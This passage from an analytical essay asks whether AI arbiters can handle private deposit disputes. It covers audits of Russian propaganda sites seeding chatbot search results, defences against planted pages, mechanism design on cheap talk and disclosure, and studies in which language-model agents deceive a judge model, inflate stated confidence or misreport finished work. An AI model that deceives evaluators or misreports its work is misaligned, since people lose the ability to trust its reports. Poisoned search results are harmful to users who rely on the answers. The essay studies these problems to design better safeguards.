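Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition. This weakened the effect of repetition but usually didn't restore the original ranking. They got better results by training one small model, Gemma 3 4B, to answer the same way whether or not a table appeared twice, and also prompting it to consider credibility. In contests between a government source and an unattributed table, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6. The model also lost about a quarter of its original preference for the government source.

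The models were all open models released before 2026, and they had to answer immediately with a single letter. A larger model that reasons before answering might notice that two tables are identical. Copies would be harder to recognize on the real web, where their wording often differs.

### What planted news sites have achieved

Most evidence about seeding in practice concerns Russian propaganda. The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers in dozens of languages. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reports in *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its English-language sites had only 955 visitors a month. NewsGuard infers that the network's intended audience is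 search engines and chatbots.

NewsGuard asked 10 chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues doubted NewsGuard's conclusions in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) and put 13 questions, five of them adapted from its report, to four chatbots. In 2026, the British think tank Demos tested models from five companies on 50 stories from a sanctioned Russian organisation, according to Lasi.lv's *Mākslīgā intelekta čatboti citē Kremļa propagandu*. The test produced 3,000 answers, according to InternetUA's *ШІ відтворює російські фейки* (2026). The same year, the Global Disinformation Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on topics that Kremlin-aligned sites cover and mainstream outlets mostly don't (*Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs*, 2026).

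| Audit | Answers | Share that repeated a claim | What counted as repeating |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 33.6% | Stating the claim as fact, or with only a caveat urging caution |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 5% | Confirming the claim |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | 16.6% | Using the organisation's material in a way that could help spread it |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | About 70% | Repeating the claim, with or without a warning |

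The rates differ partly because the audits asked different questions. NewsGuard asked about each claim once neutrally, once as if it were true, and once as somebody trying to produce misinformation. When it asked why the Ukrainian president had banned the social network Truth Social, six of the 10 chatbots repeated the false story that he had. Alyukov and colleagues instead asked whether he had banned it. Leading questions also reduced accuracy in *Framing QA*, so a fact-checking system should turn the landlord's claim into a neutral question before it searches.

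NewsGuard's 33.6% figure is also weak evidence that the network caused the false answers. About 151 answers repeated a false claim, but only 56 linked to the network's false stories, and some of those links were in answers that debunked the stories. Two of the chatbots never cite sources, so the network could have influenced more answers than the links show. But the network copies its stories from other outlets, and the chatbots could have found them there. Alyukov and colleagues add that NewsGuard did not publish its full set of questions or its scoring rules.

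In their own audit, 34 answers (8%) cited the network, and only four of these used it to support a false claim. All 34 were responses to the ten narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. None of the 96 answers to the three broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, cited it. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that the main cause is data voids, topics on which a search finds few reliable sources, rather than successful manipulation of the models. In a test by the German broadcaster NDR, chatbots cited the network in 2 of 30 queries, although its German site had published more than 800,000 articles, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

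Alyukov and colleagues asked all their questions on one day and acknowledge that their sample is small. According to their appendix, *Additional methodological details* (2025), the chatbots chose whether to search the web. The 8% figure might therefore understate the exposure of an arbiter that always searches.

GDI's much higher rate fits the data-void explanation, because GDI picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage. Claude flagged or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral. Judging from GDI's percentages, Claude presented the claim as true in about 20% of all its answers and Mistral in about 34%. Answers also varied from run to run. GDI asked Mistral eight times whether Russia had captured a certain Ukrainian village, and the replies ranged from "there is no evidence" to a plain yes.

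OpenAI objected that GPT-4.1 Mini, the model tested in the Demos study, was no longer in use and had only been available to developers through the API. That matters to people who use ChatGPT, but less so to arbitration providers, who would normally use an API and might well choose a small, cheap model.

The two sides disagree less than their headlines suggest. An article in Ridl argues that their findings are compatible, because propaganda does best on obscure topics, where little else has been published. A model that searches for these topics finds the planted story, whether the network targets them or just publishes so much that it covers them.

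### Why private disputes are harder

Alyukov and colleagues think that ordinary users will rarely meet planted claims, because someone has to ask a very specific question about a poorly covered topic, and the chatbot's safeguards have to fail. An arbiter that looks up the bedroom's last paint job is always asking that kind of question. The only source may be a single blog post by the landlord or a single review by the tenant's sister.

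The proposed remedy for data voids, more good journalism on neglected topics, won't help either, because no reporter will investigate the paint. A landlord may need only one page to mislead the arbiter, far fewer than the millions of articles a propaganda network publishes to compete for attention on public questions.

Search can also find the wrong person. Schuster and colleagues list ambiguous names and outdated documents among the causes of conflicting search results. A complaint about a landlord with the same name in another town could count against this one, and he might never learn why he lost. If the search finds nothing, the arbiter learns little, because most honest landlords have never written about their paint online.

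An arbiter is harder to mislead about public facts, such as what painters charge for one wall, how long interior paint usually lasts, or what the law counts as ordinary wear. Many people with no stake in this deposit have written about these questions, so a page planted by the landlord would be one among many. Painters' websites might overstate prices to attract better-paying customers, but the arbiter could check several of them. These sources wouldn't settle what this particular repair should cost, though they would show whether a quote of 600 euros is unusual.

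Even on public topics, search doesn't make a model reliable. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that chatbots repeated false news claims in 35% of answers in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) links the increase to chatbots declining fewer questions and gaining access to the web. Both changes made chatbots more accurate on some questions but led them to spread more falsehoods on others. By January 2026 the rate was still more than 28%, according to NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026). NewsGuard picks false claims that are already spreading online, so these rates don't apply to a question about how long paint lasts.

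An operator could base a rule on this difference and allow the model only searches that leave out the parties, the address and anyone who gave evidence. The model could look up the cost of repainting a wall but not the landlord. A simple program could enforce this by checking every search for names from the case file. The rule would exclude some good evidence, such as the old advertisement, but a party who knows about the advertisement could still submit it.

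### Defences when the model may search for the parties

Blocking known bad sites is the most obvious defence, and GDI tested it on Claude. Excluding a list of 191 sites cut the number of matched answers with those sites in their search results from 30 of 34 to one. But the share of answers that agreed with the claim hardly differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 of 34 in the other, though the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit. According to NewsGuard, such lists fall short because the Pravda network keeps adding new sites and the same stories remain available where the network found them. Private disputes have no such list, because nobody keeps track of sites like a blog run by a landlord's relative.

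Checking whether sources are independent guards against copied text, and Schuster and colleagues' results suggest doing this before the model reads anything. An operator could group pages that trace back to the same origin and show the text once, with all the sources listed above it. Repetition had little effect in their experiments when the text was presented this way. Current models may be able to help trace the pages. When GDI asked Claude about the Ukrainian village, Claude answered that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the defence ministry. A landlord's page and his cousin's page are harder to connect, because the text may not show that the two are related.

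An operator could also count only pages published before the dispute began. The landlord had less reason to mislead an arbiter two years ago, so an old advertisement for a "newly decorated" flat deserves more weight than a blog post from last week. The advertisement isn't neutral, though, because he wanted to attract tenants. Website owners can change the date on a page, so a copy in an independent web archive is better evidence than the date. The rule would also exclude honest evidence that appeared later, such as a housing inspector's report. The experiments on convincing pages don't show whether models would use dates well, because Wan and colleagues removed the dates and Schuster and colleagues varied only the type and features of the source.

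Showing the sources to the other party adds knowledge the model lacks. The tenant may recognise that the photographs in the advertisement show a different flat, and the landlord may know that the author of a bad review is the tenant's sister. A citation alone rarely reveals such facts. In Alyukov and colleagues' audit, 30 answers cited the Pravda network without using it to support a false claim, but only one of them identified the site as a source of disinformation. About a third of the 30 presented its stories as one side of "conflicting reports".

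The parties need to see everything the model read, not only what it cited. GDI found that Claude searched the web in two ways, one of which produced no citations, so the researchers had to work out its sources from the text of its answers. An operator should therefore record every page the model retrieves, send the list to both sides and give them time to reply before the arbiter decides. If neither side can work out who wrote a page about one of them, the arbiter has little reason to rely on it.

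## Can a mediator that cannot check reports reward honesty?

An arbiter that can't check the parties' accounts could still try to give them a reason to tell the truth. Economists study how to do this in mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules that determines what each party may report and what outcome follows from each combination of reports. Awarding the average of two parties' claims is a simple example. A mechanism is incentive compatible if no party gains by misreporting when the others report truthfully.

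The hardest case is cheap talk, meaning statements that people can make without any direct loss and that nobody can check. Suppose for now that everything the landlord and the tenant say about the flat is cheap talk.

### Why complicated procedures don't help

Nobody could test every procedure an operator might use, such as interviews, several rounds of offers or secret votes. Roger Myerson's revelation principle makes testing them all unnecessary. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) explains that we lose nothing by considering only procedures in which each informed party makes one report and does best by making it truthful.

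The proof starts with any procedure in which each party already uses its best strategy, given what the other does. It replaces that procedure with a program that asks both parties for the facts and then carries out their old strategies for them. If the landlord could gain by lying to the program, he could also have gained by behaving differently in the old procedure. But he was already doing the best he could, so he has no reason to lie. The program therefore reaches the same outcome with honest reports. This means that if no honest rule can produce a certain result, no other procedure can either.

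### The same two reports, whoever is lying

The arbiter's task is easiest if both parties know all the facts. Let *t* be the damage the tenant caused, and let *x*(*a*, *b*) be the landlord's share of the 2,000 euros when he reports *a* and the tenant reports *b*. The tenant gets the rest.

If the damage is *t* and the tenant reports it, the landlord must not gain by reporting some other amount *s*:

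*x*(*s*, *t*) ≤ *x*(*t*, *t*)

If the damage is *s* and the landlord reports it, the tenant must not gain by reporting *t*. The tenant gains when the landlord's share falls, so:

*x*(*s*, *t*) ≥ *x*(*s*, *s*)

Together these give *x*(*s*, *s*) ≤ *x*(*t*, *t*). Since *s* and *t* could be any two amounts, the same argument with the letters swapped gives *x*(*t*, *t*) ≤ *x*(*s*, *s*). The two shares must be equal, so the award can't depend on the damage.

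Suppose a landlord should get 600 euros from a tenant if the plaster was sound and nothing if it was already loose. The landlord says it was sound and the tenant says it was loose. Any award above zero rewards a landlord who is lying, and any award below 600 euros rewards a tenant who is lying, so no award removes the reward for lying on both sides.

A more intelligent model doesn't solve this problem, because the arbiter reads the same two reports whichever party is lying. The proof assumes that a liar can say exactly what an honest person would say, that neither party minds lying, and that the arbiter has to divide the whole 2,000 euros between them. Each way to avoid the result relaxes one of these assumptions or changes what the parties want.

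The economist Eric Maskin found a more general condition, now called Maskin monotonicity. If a rule selects an outcome under one set of facts, it must select that outcome again when the facts change, unless someone now likes it less compared with the alternatives. Maskin showed that if a rule breaks this condition, no mechanism can guarantee the rule's outcome in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no party gains by changing strategy alone. A landlord and a tenant each prefer more money to less, whether the plaster was sound or loose. Their preferences never change with the facts, so only a rule that ignores the facts satisfies the condition.

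### Fining both parties when they disagree

The arbiter could punish both parties whenever their reports differ. In the plaster example, a landlord who disagrees with the tenant must end up with nothing, or he could gain by lying about loose plaster. A tenant who disagrees must end up with at most 1,400 euros, or the tenant could gain by lying about sound plaster. That leaves 600 euros that neither can have, which the arbiter could give to a charity. In general, the fines must add up to at least the difference between the two awards.

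With such fines, honest reporting is an equilibrium, and honest parties with perfect memories never pay. But the parties' rewards depend only on their reports, not on what happened. If both do best to report "sound" when the plaster was sound, they also do best to report "sound" when it was loose. The fines therefore also support equilibria in which both parties report the same falsehood, the problem Maskin's condition identifies.

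Suppose the plaster was loose, the fines are slightly larger than 600 euros, and the landlord announces that he will report sound plaster whatever happens. A tenant who believes him loses less by confirming the lie than by contradicting it. This helps whoever is more stubborn, and a letting agent with hundreds of flats can build a reputation for never giving in.

Fines also punish honest mistakes, since both parties lose money when a tenant misremembers. Most mediators couldn't impose fines anyway, because they have no power to take money from anyone.

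### When a party doesn't want everything

Cheap talk can convey some information when the speaker wants only a little more than the truth justifies. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analysed an informed sender who makes a statement to a receiver, whose action then affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

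In one example, only the landlord knows the repair cost, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000 euros. The tenant decides how much to pay and, being unusually fair, wants to pay exactly the cost. The landlord wants 100 euros more than the cost but would dislike a much larger overpayment, perhaps because he hopes to rent the tenant another flat. Each one's dissatisfaction is proportional to the square of the gap between the payment and the amount they want, so a gap twice as large is four times as bad.

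In the most informative equilibrium, the landlord can credibly say only that the cost is low (below 267 euros), medium (267 to 933 euros) or high (above 933 euros). The tenant pays the midpoint of the interval, which is 133, 600 or 1,467 euros. A landlord whose cost is 900 euros would like to receive 1,000. Saying "medium" gets him 400 euros less than that and saying "high" gets him 467 euros more, so he honestly says "medium".

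The landlord can't usefully give an exact figure, though, because if the tenant believed exact figures, he would always add 100 euros. The more their interests conflict, the less precise his credible statements can be. If he wanted 500 euros more than the cost, the tenant would learn nothing from a single statement. An ordinary landlord in a deposit dispute wants the whole 2,000 euros whatever the damage, so this solution rarely applies.

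A mediator that cannot check reports may still be able to reward honesty about the parties' priorities. A tenant may care most about getting a reference before Friday, while the landlord may care most about avoiding a bad review. The impossibility proof doesn't cover these priorities, because the parties aren't competing for the same thing. A mediator such as Dyspute.ai's Adri that asks about interests may therefore get more honest answers than one that asks about the condition of the plaster. But a tenant who knows that the landlord fears bad reviews could still exaggerate their wish to write one.

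### A mediator that adds noise

Goltsman and colleagues extended the model to ask what an arbitrator, or a mediator whose recommendation the tenant may ignore, could add. The table applies their results to the repair cost and gives the typical distance between the payment and the true cost (the root-mean-square error) under the best rule of each kind.

| How much more than the cost the landlord wants | One statement, no third party | Best mediator | Best arbitrator |
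|---|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 252 euros | 252 euros | 97 euros |
| 500 euros | 577 euros | 500 euros | 408 euros |
| 1,000 euros or more | 577 euros | 577 euros | 577 euros |

An error of 577 euros is what the tenant would get by paying 1,000 euros every time without asking anybody.

The best arbitrator lets the landlord choose his own payment up to a cap. If he wants 500 euros more than the repair costs, the cap is 1,500 euros, so a landlord whose repair costs 300 euros asks for 800 and gets it. He has no reason to lie about the cost, but only because the arbitrator overpays him by the 500 euros he wanted.

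The best mediator sometimes deliberately gives misleading advice. In the 500-euro case, the landlord privately tells the mediator the cost. If the cost is below 333 euros, the mediator recommends a payment of 500 euros. If the cost is above 333 euros, the mediator recommends 1,167 euros 90% of the time and 500 euros the other 10%.

Without that randomness, the tenant could infer from the low recommendation that the cost was below 333 euros, and would pay only about 167. A landlord with a 300-euro repair, who wants 800 euros, would then claim a high cost. Because the mediator sometimes gives the low recommendation when the cost is high, the tenant is willing to pay 500 euros after seeing it, which is close enough to 800 for the landlord to tell the truth.

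The typical error falls modestly, from 577 to 500 euros. Longer direct talks can sometimes help too. Goltsman and colleagues show that two rounds of talk do as well as the best mediator when the landlord wants at most 250 euros more than the cost, but no fixed number of rounds does as well when he wants between 250 and 1,000 euros more.

They assume only one informed party. *Divide and Confer* (2025) considers several people who each hold part of the information, and suggests that dividing the information can improve incentives because each person knows less and has fewer ways to lie. In the deposit dispute, the arbiter might ask the letting agent when the last inspection was and the painter what the wall looked like, without telling either what the other said. This works less well if the agent and the painter talk to each other, or if the landlord knows everything and tells them what to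 say.

### Confidential reports from two parties

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) models international conflicts in which each side privately knows whether it is strong or weak. Fighting destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, and a strong side does well against a weak one. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani note that private information can also cause costly trials.

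Suppose 60% of parties to deposit disputes have strong cases, and going to court uses up 400 of the 2,000 euros in dispute. Two strong parties each expect 800 euros from court, while a strong party facing a weak one expects 1,400 euros and the weak party 200. A strong party that doesn't know whether its opponent is strong expects 1,040 euros from court, so it will reject an automatic even split of 1,000 euros each. The mediator therefore has to learn who is strong, but every weak party would like to pose as strong.

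Solving the model with these numbers gives the following rule, with each party reporting in private:

| Reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes 1,000 euros each |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 1,400 and 600 euros two times in three, and 1,000 euros each otherwise |
| Both strong | Proposes 1,000 euros each four times in nine, and gives up otherwise, so the parties go to court |

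A weak party expects 840 euros whether it tells the truth or poses as strong, because posing as strong risks a court case against an opponent who really is strong. A strong party that is offered 1,000 euros would go to court if it knew its opponent was weak. Because it can't tell, it expects exactly 1,000 euros from court and accepts the offer.

With this rule, 20% of disputes end in court. Hörner and colleagues' main result is that an arbitrator with the power to impose a settlement would do no better. If the parties talked directly and truthfully, 30% would end in court, because a strong party that learned its opponent was weak would refuse an even split.

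To reward honesty, the mediator must give up on some disputes that both parties would rather settle. When both are strong, an even split would give each 1,000 euros, while court gives each only 800. If the mediator kept trying, weak parties would lose their reason to be honest. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that if the mediator can't commit to quitting, mediation may be no better than direct talks. A company could write the commitment into its software, but a company that advertises a high settlement rate will be tempted to remove it.

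The rule also seems fragile with real people. In laboratory tests of this game, people were honest with a mediator more often than with each other, but they settled no more often, even when a computer ran the best rule. Small departures from honesty cancelled the benefit.

### Settlements that no mediator can find

The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983, shows that in many cases a mediator cannot find every settlement that would make both parties better off. It concerns a buyer and a seller who each privately know what an object is worth to them. If neither can be sure in advance that a sale would benefit both, no mechanism can produce every beneficial sale without an outside subsidy, assuming that both sides take part voluntarily and act in their own interest.

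A settlement is like a sale in which the landlord sells his claim and the tenant buys an end to the dispute. Suppose the least the landlord would accept and the most the tenant would pay are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000 euros. The best possible rule settles the dispute only when the tenant's maximum exceeds the landlord's minimum by at least 500 euros. It misses about 44% of the settlements that would benefit both, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84% of the total possible gain.

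The theorem concerns what the parties are willing to accept, not what happened to the plaster, so it limits even a mediator like Adri, which needn't decide who is telling the truth. If Adri asks the tenant for an ideal outcome and uses the answer to propose a settlement, the tenant has a reason to name a low figure. Both parties may understate their flexibility so much that a good settlement looks impossible.

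### Does the better misreporter win?

Lying usually has drawbacks for the liar. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists three: penalties after an audit, the work of falsifying a report, and people's dislike of lying. A landlord who wants to exaggerate may need to find a cooperative painter and make up details that fit the photographs, and he may feel guilty.

Suppose the true repair cost is 1,000 euros, and the arbiter awards the average of the two claims. Shading a claim by *e* euros moves the award by *e*/2 and costs the party *ce*²/2, where *c* is lower for a more skilled misreporter. Each party therefore maximises:

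*e*/2 − *ce*²/2

The best amount of shading is *e* = 1/(2*c*). An experienced landlord with a *c* of 0.00125 claims 400 euros too much, and a tenant with a *c* of 0.00625 claims 80 euros too little. Their claims are 1,400 and 920 euros, and the award is 1,160 euros.

The landlord, the better misreporter, is awarded an extra 160 euros, but shading by 400 euros costs him the equivalent of 100 euros in effort, risk and guilt. He ends up 60 euros better off than if both had been honest. The tenant loses 180 euros, including 20 euros for the tenant's own shading. If both had the landlord's skill, they would claim 1,400 and 600 euros and the award would be correct. Each would bear a 100-euro cost for the same award they would get if both were honest. Yet neither could safely stop, because an honest landlord facing a skilled tenant would get only 800 euros.

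Making lying easier for both parties increases the skilled party's advantage. If a language model makes lying half as difficult for both, perhaps by helping them invent consistent details, the landlord misstates the facts by 800 euros and the tenant by 160, and the award rises to 1,320 euros. Giving both parties the same writing tool therefore doesn't necessarily make the dispute fairer.

An arbiter could try to correct for exaggeration. In Kartik's model, the receiver expects inflated claims and discounts them, so the sender doesn't systematically deceive anyone. But the sender has to keep inflating, because the receiver would also discount an honest claim. In the deposit example, an arbiter that could predict how much each party misstates the cost would subtract 400 euros from the landlord's claim, add 80 to the tenant's, and award the correct 1,000. But it would also reduce an honest landlord's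 claim of 1,000 euros to 600, and award him only 800.

A real arbiter doesn't know how skilled each party is. If it corrects both claims by the same amount, the corrections cancel out and the award stays at 1,160 euros. If it discounts all letting agents' claims heavily, it awards honest agents too little.

The landlord also can't claim more than the 2,000-euro deposit, which limits exaggeration. Kartik shows that when claims have an upper limit, people with the highest true values make the same top claims, so the receiver can't tell them apart. Reports approach the truth as lying becomes worse for the sender, and more senders make the highest claims as that downside nearly disappears. The most useful thing an operator can do in this model is make lying worse for the sender, for example by checking some claims and penalising false ones.

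### Language models competing for a judge's choice

Language models that write or negotiate for the parties may also learn that misreporting gets better results. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), pairs of models competed for contracts in 50 invented scenarios, and GPT-4o chose the winner as the client. In one scenario, a clothing brand wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most 5,000 dollars. One bidder could build it for 3,500 dollars but needed 21 days, and the other could build it in 10 days but needed 6,500 dollars, so neither could honestly promise to meet both limits.

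Ying and colleagues told the client to choose a winner only from what the bidders had written, so it could not check any claim. The first question in its instructions was whether each bidder had "explicitly" promised to meet the requirements. The client also considered price and whether the bidder sounded trustworthy. A bidder that lied about its schedule therefore looked better than one that admitted it would be late. An arbiter would create the same incentive to lie if it awarded money to whichever party's statement covered every legal requirement, without asking for evidence.

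The models lied even when the instructions did not mention deception. Another copy of GPT-4o, which could see each bidder's true abilities, found at least one falsehood in 84% to 94% of the first bidder's sessions, depending on the model. The bidders then reviewed one session, learned whether they had won and rewrote their strategies. After this, the six models' win rates rose from 2–10% to 20–48%, and the models included falsehoods in more of their messages.

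The rise in win rates is weak evidence because the starting rates don't make sense. Every contest should have one winner, but the first and second bidders' win rates add up to at most 16% for any model. When bidders debated over several rounds, the two rates add up to 100%. Ying and colleagues don't explain the difference. If the starting rates are too low, much of the reported improvement may come from that error rather than from better lies.

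The comparison between honest and deceptive strategies is also unclear. Gemini 2.5 Pro won all its contests when advised to win honestly, but the auditor still counted more than five false claims per session from it, compared with fewer than four in the condition without advice. The experiment therefore never compared liars with consistently honest bidders. Each model also revised its strategy only once, so the results can't support the paper's claim that deception is stable over the long run.

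GPT-4o's choices matched those of two human experts in 96% of 50 sessions. This suggests that people who read the same statements and used the same criteria would have chosen the same winners. The agreement doesn't show that the winners deserved to win, since the experts couldn't check the statements either.

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) measured how far incentives alone change a report by varying the reward while keeping a model's proposed answer, evidence and initial confidence fixed. When selection depended on stated confidence, the models reported confidence an average of 0.218 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, than when they were neutrally asked to report it again. Of the models that could get selected by raising their confidence, 95.8% raised it enough.

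The experimenters then added a Brier score, a rule that rewards accurate confidence by penalising the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). Someone who is right 70% of the time minimises the average penalty by reporting 0.7, so the rule would be incentive compatible if the score were all that mattered. It reduced the inflation to 0.070, but 51.6% of the models still raised their confidence enough to get selected. Such a rule also requires someone to find out who was right, which an arbiter of private facts often never does.

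Models seem to exploit simple rules better than complicated ones. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) tested rules that match applicants to places according to their stated preferences. Under the Boston mechanism, which serves first choices first, applicants can gain by hiding their true favourite if it is too popular. When the agents had full information about everybody's preferences and the number of places, some misreported in this way and got better places at others' expense. Under a more complicated rule that applicants could also manipulate, misreporting often hurt the agents that did it. Complicated rules may therefore lead agents to misreport against their own interests rather than report honestly.

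*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the related question of whether models keep their word. Nine models played simple games in which each player had publicly announced a move. On average, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. But the experimenters had assigned the announcements, so the models had not chosen to make these promises, and the games had no judge to persuade.

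Newer models may behave differently. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested models that use tools to complete tasks under pressure, for example when an obstacle prevents them from finishing. A model judge classified few of GPT-6 Astra's runs as deceptive and none of Claude Opus 5's clear-cut runs, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate. False claims about finished work differ from one-sided claims about a wall, though, so a model that reports its own failures honestly might still write a slanted statement for a client.

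An arbitration provider could test this by adapting the confidence experiment. It would give the same model the landlord's complete file twice, once asking for a neutral account and once telling it that the landlord's payment depends on the arbiter's decision. Over many runs, the false statements and omissions found only in the second account would show how much misreporting the incentive causes.

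## How much does evidence that can be checked change the incentives?

The proof that a mediator can't reward honesty when reports can't be verified assumed that a liar can say whatever an honest person would say. That assumption fails for verifiable evidence, such as an authentic bank record or a dated photograph, because a party can withhold it but can't fake it. If the bedroom wall was sound when the tenant moved in, the tenant can claim that it was cracked but can't produce a genuine photograph from that day showing cracks.

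### Why hiding the photographs doesn't help

Suppose the tenant photographed the wall on moving day, and the photographs settle how much of the 600-euro repair the tenant should pay. The amount is equally likely to be 0, 150, 300, 450 or 600 euros. The arbiter knows that the photographs exist but can't make the tenant show them.

If tenants never showed their photographs, the arbiter would charge each of them the average, 300 euros. A tenant who owes nothing would therefore show them. The remaining silent tenants owe 375 euros on average, so the arbiter charges them that, and a tenant who owes 150 euros now does better by showing the photographs too. The charge for silence then rises to 450 euros, so the tenant who owes 300 shows them, and then to 525, so the tenant who owes 450 does the same. Only a tenant who owes the full 600 euros has nothing to gain by showing the photographs, so the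 arbiter can infer that a silent tenant owes 600. Economists call this process unravelling.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved the result for a salesman who may conceal facts about a product but can't misstate them. He credited the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument. The proof is that no tenant will pay more than the photographs justify, because showing them would reduce the charge, and a rational arbiter's charges are correct on average, so if no tenant pays too much, none can pay too little.

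The result holds only if the evidence is authentic and costs nothing to show. The arbiter also has to know what each party wants, treat anything withheld with what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", and know when something is missing. Milgrom acknowledges that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know".

Unravelling can stop early if presenting evidence takes money or time. *Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Testimony* (Emons and Fluet, 2009) models two parties who both know the true damages and can distort their evidence at a cost. If the arbiter expects damages of 600 euros and presenting a case costs 100, neither party presents a case when the true figure is between 500 and 700. If both are silent, the arbiter should infer that the true damages are close to the expected figure, not that somebody is hiding the worst.

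How much the arbiter can read also matters. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the others are no better than the least favorable one reported. Similarly, if a landlord has ten photographs of damage but is allowed to file only three, the arbiter should assume that the other seven show no more damage than the mildest of the three. A language model can read all ten, so the operator has little reason to set such a limit.

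In a settlement, evidence can also hurt the party who shows it. A tenant who proves to the landlord that they could afford 1,500 euros may just receive a higher demand. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) covers a broad class of these situations, such as a buyer who can prove how much a product is worth to her before the seller names a final price. It finds that the possible outcomes include partial disclosure and no disclosure.

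### What if there are no photographs?

A tenant who presents no evidence may not have any. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) asked why managers withhold forecasts whose release would not harm their firm's earnings. One of his explanations is that investors don't know whether the manager has a forecast, so they can't treat silence as proof of bad news.

The table applies this idea to the wall. The arbiter knows what share of tenants have photographs, but not whether this tenant does.

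| Tenants who have photographs | Charge after silence | Saving for a tenant who hides photographs that justify 600 euros |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 600 euros | 0 euros |
| 90% | 493 euros | 107 euros |
| 50% | 364 euros | 236 euros |
| 10% | 310 euros | 290 euros |

As photographs become more common, hiding them becomes less profitable, but an honest tenant who has none pays more. When 90% of tenants have photographs, a tenant who owes nothing but has lost the phone with the photographs pays 493 euros. Requiring both parties to sign a photographic record on moving day would help with both problems, because almost every tenant would then have the evidence.

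Courts limit adverse inference for a similar reason. *SG-LegalCite* (2026), a test of how well models find Singapore precedents, includes a divorce case in which the wife had not disclosed statements from a bank account. The court could draw an adverse inference only if some evidence already pointed against her and she had particular access to the missing information. The judge inferred that she had savings in the account and adjusted the division of assets by 5% in the husband's favor, which is much milder than assuming the worst. In the deposit dispute, the same rule would support an inference against a landlord who won't produce his painter's invoice, provided that something else suggests the paint was old.

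Some people also disclose facts that hurt them. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) represents whatever encourages or discourages disclosure as a single cost or benefit that only the sender knows. Uncertainty about this cost can lead senders to systematically disclose unfavorable news. For example, a tenant may find it easier to upload a whole album than to sort through it. An arbiter therefore shouldn't take an unfavorable photograph as proof that the tenant has disclosed everything.

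### Do language models draw an adverse inference?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a model holds it against a party when that party fails to produce evidence. The closest is *When Absence Is Evidence* (2026), which tests whether models can tell when the absence of something from a record justifies answering "no" and when the right answer is "unknown". An arbiter must be able to do this before it can draw an adverse inference. But the models had to judge what the evidence supports, not why a party might have withheld something.

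Many models proceed even when a decisive fact is missing. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) describes research by Yang and colleagues in which models silently assumed values for omitted facts 41.1% of the time. In *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), four leading AI platforms received the relevant law and official guidance on benefit claims. They were right in only 15% of cases that lacked key facts, because they ruled on eligibility when they should have deferred. Detailed instructions to hold back made them defer on clear cases too. A procedure that used a checklist of required evidence was right in 89% of cases overall.

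Two smaller models did better in a fact-checking test. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) replaced the relevant evidence for 300 claims with material written for other claims. A model with 9 billion parameters still gave a verdict on 43 claims, and one with 27 billion did so on 21. Most of these verdicts went against the claim (32 of 43 and 14 of 21). The smaller model may have been relying on general knowledge rather than suspecting unsupported claims, since 33 of its 43 verdicts matched those it gave with the full evidence. It wouldn't have such knowledge about a private fact, such as one about a bedroom wall.

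Deferring is also different from drawing an inference from silence. If the landlord won't say when he last painted, an arbiter that answers "unknown" has noticed the gap but lets him benefit from it, unless he has the burden of proof. A direct test could use pairs of files missing the same document, where one file shows that the party has it and the other shows that it was lost in a flood. A good arbiter should rule against the party more often when the party has the document.

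### Can opposing parties make up for a trusting arbiter?

An arbiter that isn't suspicious may still reach the right result if each party can prove what the other leaves out. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) find that competition between the parties isn't generally sufficient when the arbiter is unsophisticated, but it can be if the parties' interests are opposed enough. A sophisticated, well-informed arbiter may not need competition.

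Suppose the full facts justify an award of 600 euros, and both parties know and can prove all of them. If the landlord's file would persuade a trusting arbiter to award 2,000 euros, the tenant can file the proof that the paint was old. If the tenant's file would persuade the arbiter to award nothing, the landlord can file the proof that the plaster was sound. Any wrong award hurts one of them, and that party can correct it by filing everything.

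This is encouraging for language models because the arbiter doesn't have to infer anything from silence. Khan and colleagues' debates came close to meeting the conditions, because both debaters could quote from the same story. But in the deposit dispute, the tenant can't prove how old the paint is. Both parties might also gain from the same falsehood. If the tenant's insurer is paying, neither has a reason to prove the repair cost less than the quote.

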